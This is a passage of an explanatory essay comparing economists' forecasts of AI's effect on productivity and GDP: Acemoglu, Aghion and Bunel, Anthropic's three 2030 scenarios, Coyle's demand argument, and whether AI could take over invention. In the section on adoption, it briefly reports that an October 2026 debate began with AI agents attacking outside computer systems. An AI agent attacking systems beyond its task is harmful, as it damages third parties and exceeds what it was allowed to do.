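Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, used the same theorem that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He forecast that AI would raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.

According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu judged that AI could automate simple office and cognitive tasks making up about 20% of US work by the end of the 2020s. He expected firms to automate only a quarter of that, or 5% of all work, within ten years, because electricity and computers spread slowly. A total productivity gain of 0.71% then implies an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks.

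In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also used Acemoglu's framework, but with more optimistic inputs, and estimated a gain of about 0.7 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's own estimate. The formula multiplies its inputs, so the result can be ten times larger without any single input being ten times larger. If AI could do 40% of work, firms adopted it for half of that, and the average saving were 35%, productivity would rise by 7% over ten years.

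How much AI saves on each task is the hardest input to settle. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. In both, AI can reach tasks that account for 18% to 20% of wages. But people in experiments worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the Claude data imply 9 to 12 times as fast. The higher range is hard to believe as an average because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Anthropic's own economists assume far smaller gains in their scenarios.

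Acemoglu thinks even the experiments overstate AI's productivity gains. He told Fortune (2026) that most of them study easy, well-defined tasks that do not represent the economy. In October 2026 he still predicted that AI would add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. (GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also buy more equipment.) He called his figure for the share of work that AI will replace a "guesstimate", and he concedes that AI models have improved faster than he expected.

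Adoption also depends on how much freedom people have to experiment. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects an October 2026 debate that began with AI agents' attacks on outside computer systems. Acemoglu suspects that such agents are brittle and will malfunction more often as people demand more of them. By Gans's account, he wants to confine AI to safe areas. Gans replies that this would leave experimentation to a few people and slow discovery, and that society can learn to manage the risks as they appear. Under such a policy, AI could spread slowly even if it became very capable.

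Both forecasts leave out AI that speeds up research or creates new kinds of work, because the formula adds up savings only on tasks that people already do. AI Frontiers lists whether AI can automate innovation as one of the three main questions that divide the forecasters.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built three scenarios for 2030 from a more detailed model of tasks, which includes a small role for research:

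| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Capital's share of income | 41% | 44% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
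| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast in size, but reaches it by 2030 instead of after ten years. Korinek and colleagues place Aghion and Bunel's estimate near the substantial scenario.

The scenarios start from the same figures and hardly differ before 2027. The share of suitable work in which firms use AI would have to grow by about 22% a year to reach the modest scenario, 49% to reach the substantial one and 67% to reach the extreme one. The number of firms using AI in the Census survey has lately grown by about 35% a year, which is between the first two rates, but the number of firms is a poor measure of how much work they do with AI. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the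 economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI improves and spreads.

Capital's share of income may be a clearer signal than GDP. In the extreme scenario, it rises by 15 percentage points in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus found. A recession or a boom in data centres could be mistaken for the early part of a change in growth, but would be less likely to cause such a rapid rise in capital's share.

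Several economists consider the extreme scenario unlikely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline. Jones, who helped write the scenarios, expects only modest effects in the medium term, as Conversable Economist notes.

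The Korea Times article is more sceptical. It argues that AI will mainly help manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the US and UK economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. The article treats this gain as small, but spread over ten years it would almost double US growth.

The last row of the table matters most for whether AI replaces the inventor. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because physical tasks slow research and ideas get harder to find (the model sets β at 3.1). Nearly all of the 15.4% growth comes from automating existing cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues consider the small effect on ideas a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

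The public is divided on the same point. In a survey of 10,980 US adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40% said it never would be.

### Whether demand limits AI's effect

The economist Diane Coyle replied to Anthropic's scenarios in December 2026 in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*. She argues that economists ask too much about what AI can produce and too little about what people will want from it. In her account, economic growth comes from solving problems that people care about, and a problem stops driving growth once someone solves it.

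Coyle's examples are light and printing. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light, compared with less than half a second by the late twentieth century. Modern life depends on electricity, but generating it makes up only about 2% of UK GDP, and printing only 0.5%. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way as its services become cheap. People would then spend relatively more on things such as trust, human relationships and handmade goods.

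Coyle recognises that electricity's small share of GDP doesn't mean it contributed little. Her argument is about where growth will come from next, and it is close to Nordhaus's test of consumer spending. Both depend on whether people spend a larger or smaller share of their income on something when its price collapses. The record since 1929 mostly supports Coyle, with information services as the exception. The software that Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied also fits her argument, because programmers released more of it without attracting more downloads.

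But her argument doesn't settle whether people or machines will do the inventing. When electricity became cheap, human inventors still had to solve the next problem, whereas human-level AI could start working on it. Human demand would then influence what the machines researched but wouldn't limit how fast they did it.

### Why today's figures can't settle the break view

Slow growth today is compatible with the break view because that view concerns AI that nobody has built yet. Nordhaus found no singularity approaching, but his airline example shows why the change could come late. An airline that goes from two pilots per plane to one doubles each pilot's productivity, and going from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Until the last pilot leaves, the airline still needs more pilots to fly more planes, and its figures look like ordinary progress. Growth also looks ordinary for decades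 in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures.

The economic figures so far contradict predictions that existing AI would transform the economy by 2026. The break view would also be in serious doubt if AI companies announced that their systems could do everything a person can, and ten years later productivity and capital's share of income had hardly moved. Until then, the break view is compatible with any figures, so its supporters need other evidence, such as the falling amount of human work in AI research.

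Fast adoption would not confirm the break view either. Half the country could use AI every day for emails and spreadsheets while people still made all the discoveries. Even growth of 15% a year could come from a very large level effect. It mostly does in the extreme scenario, where AI quickly takes over work that people already know how to do. Once AI had taken over all the cognitive work it could, growth would slow again unless machines were also inventing.
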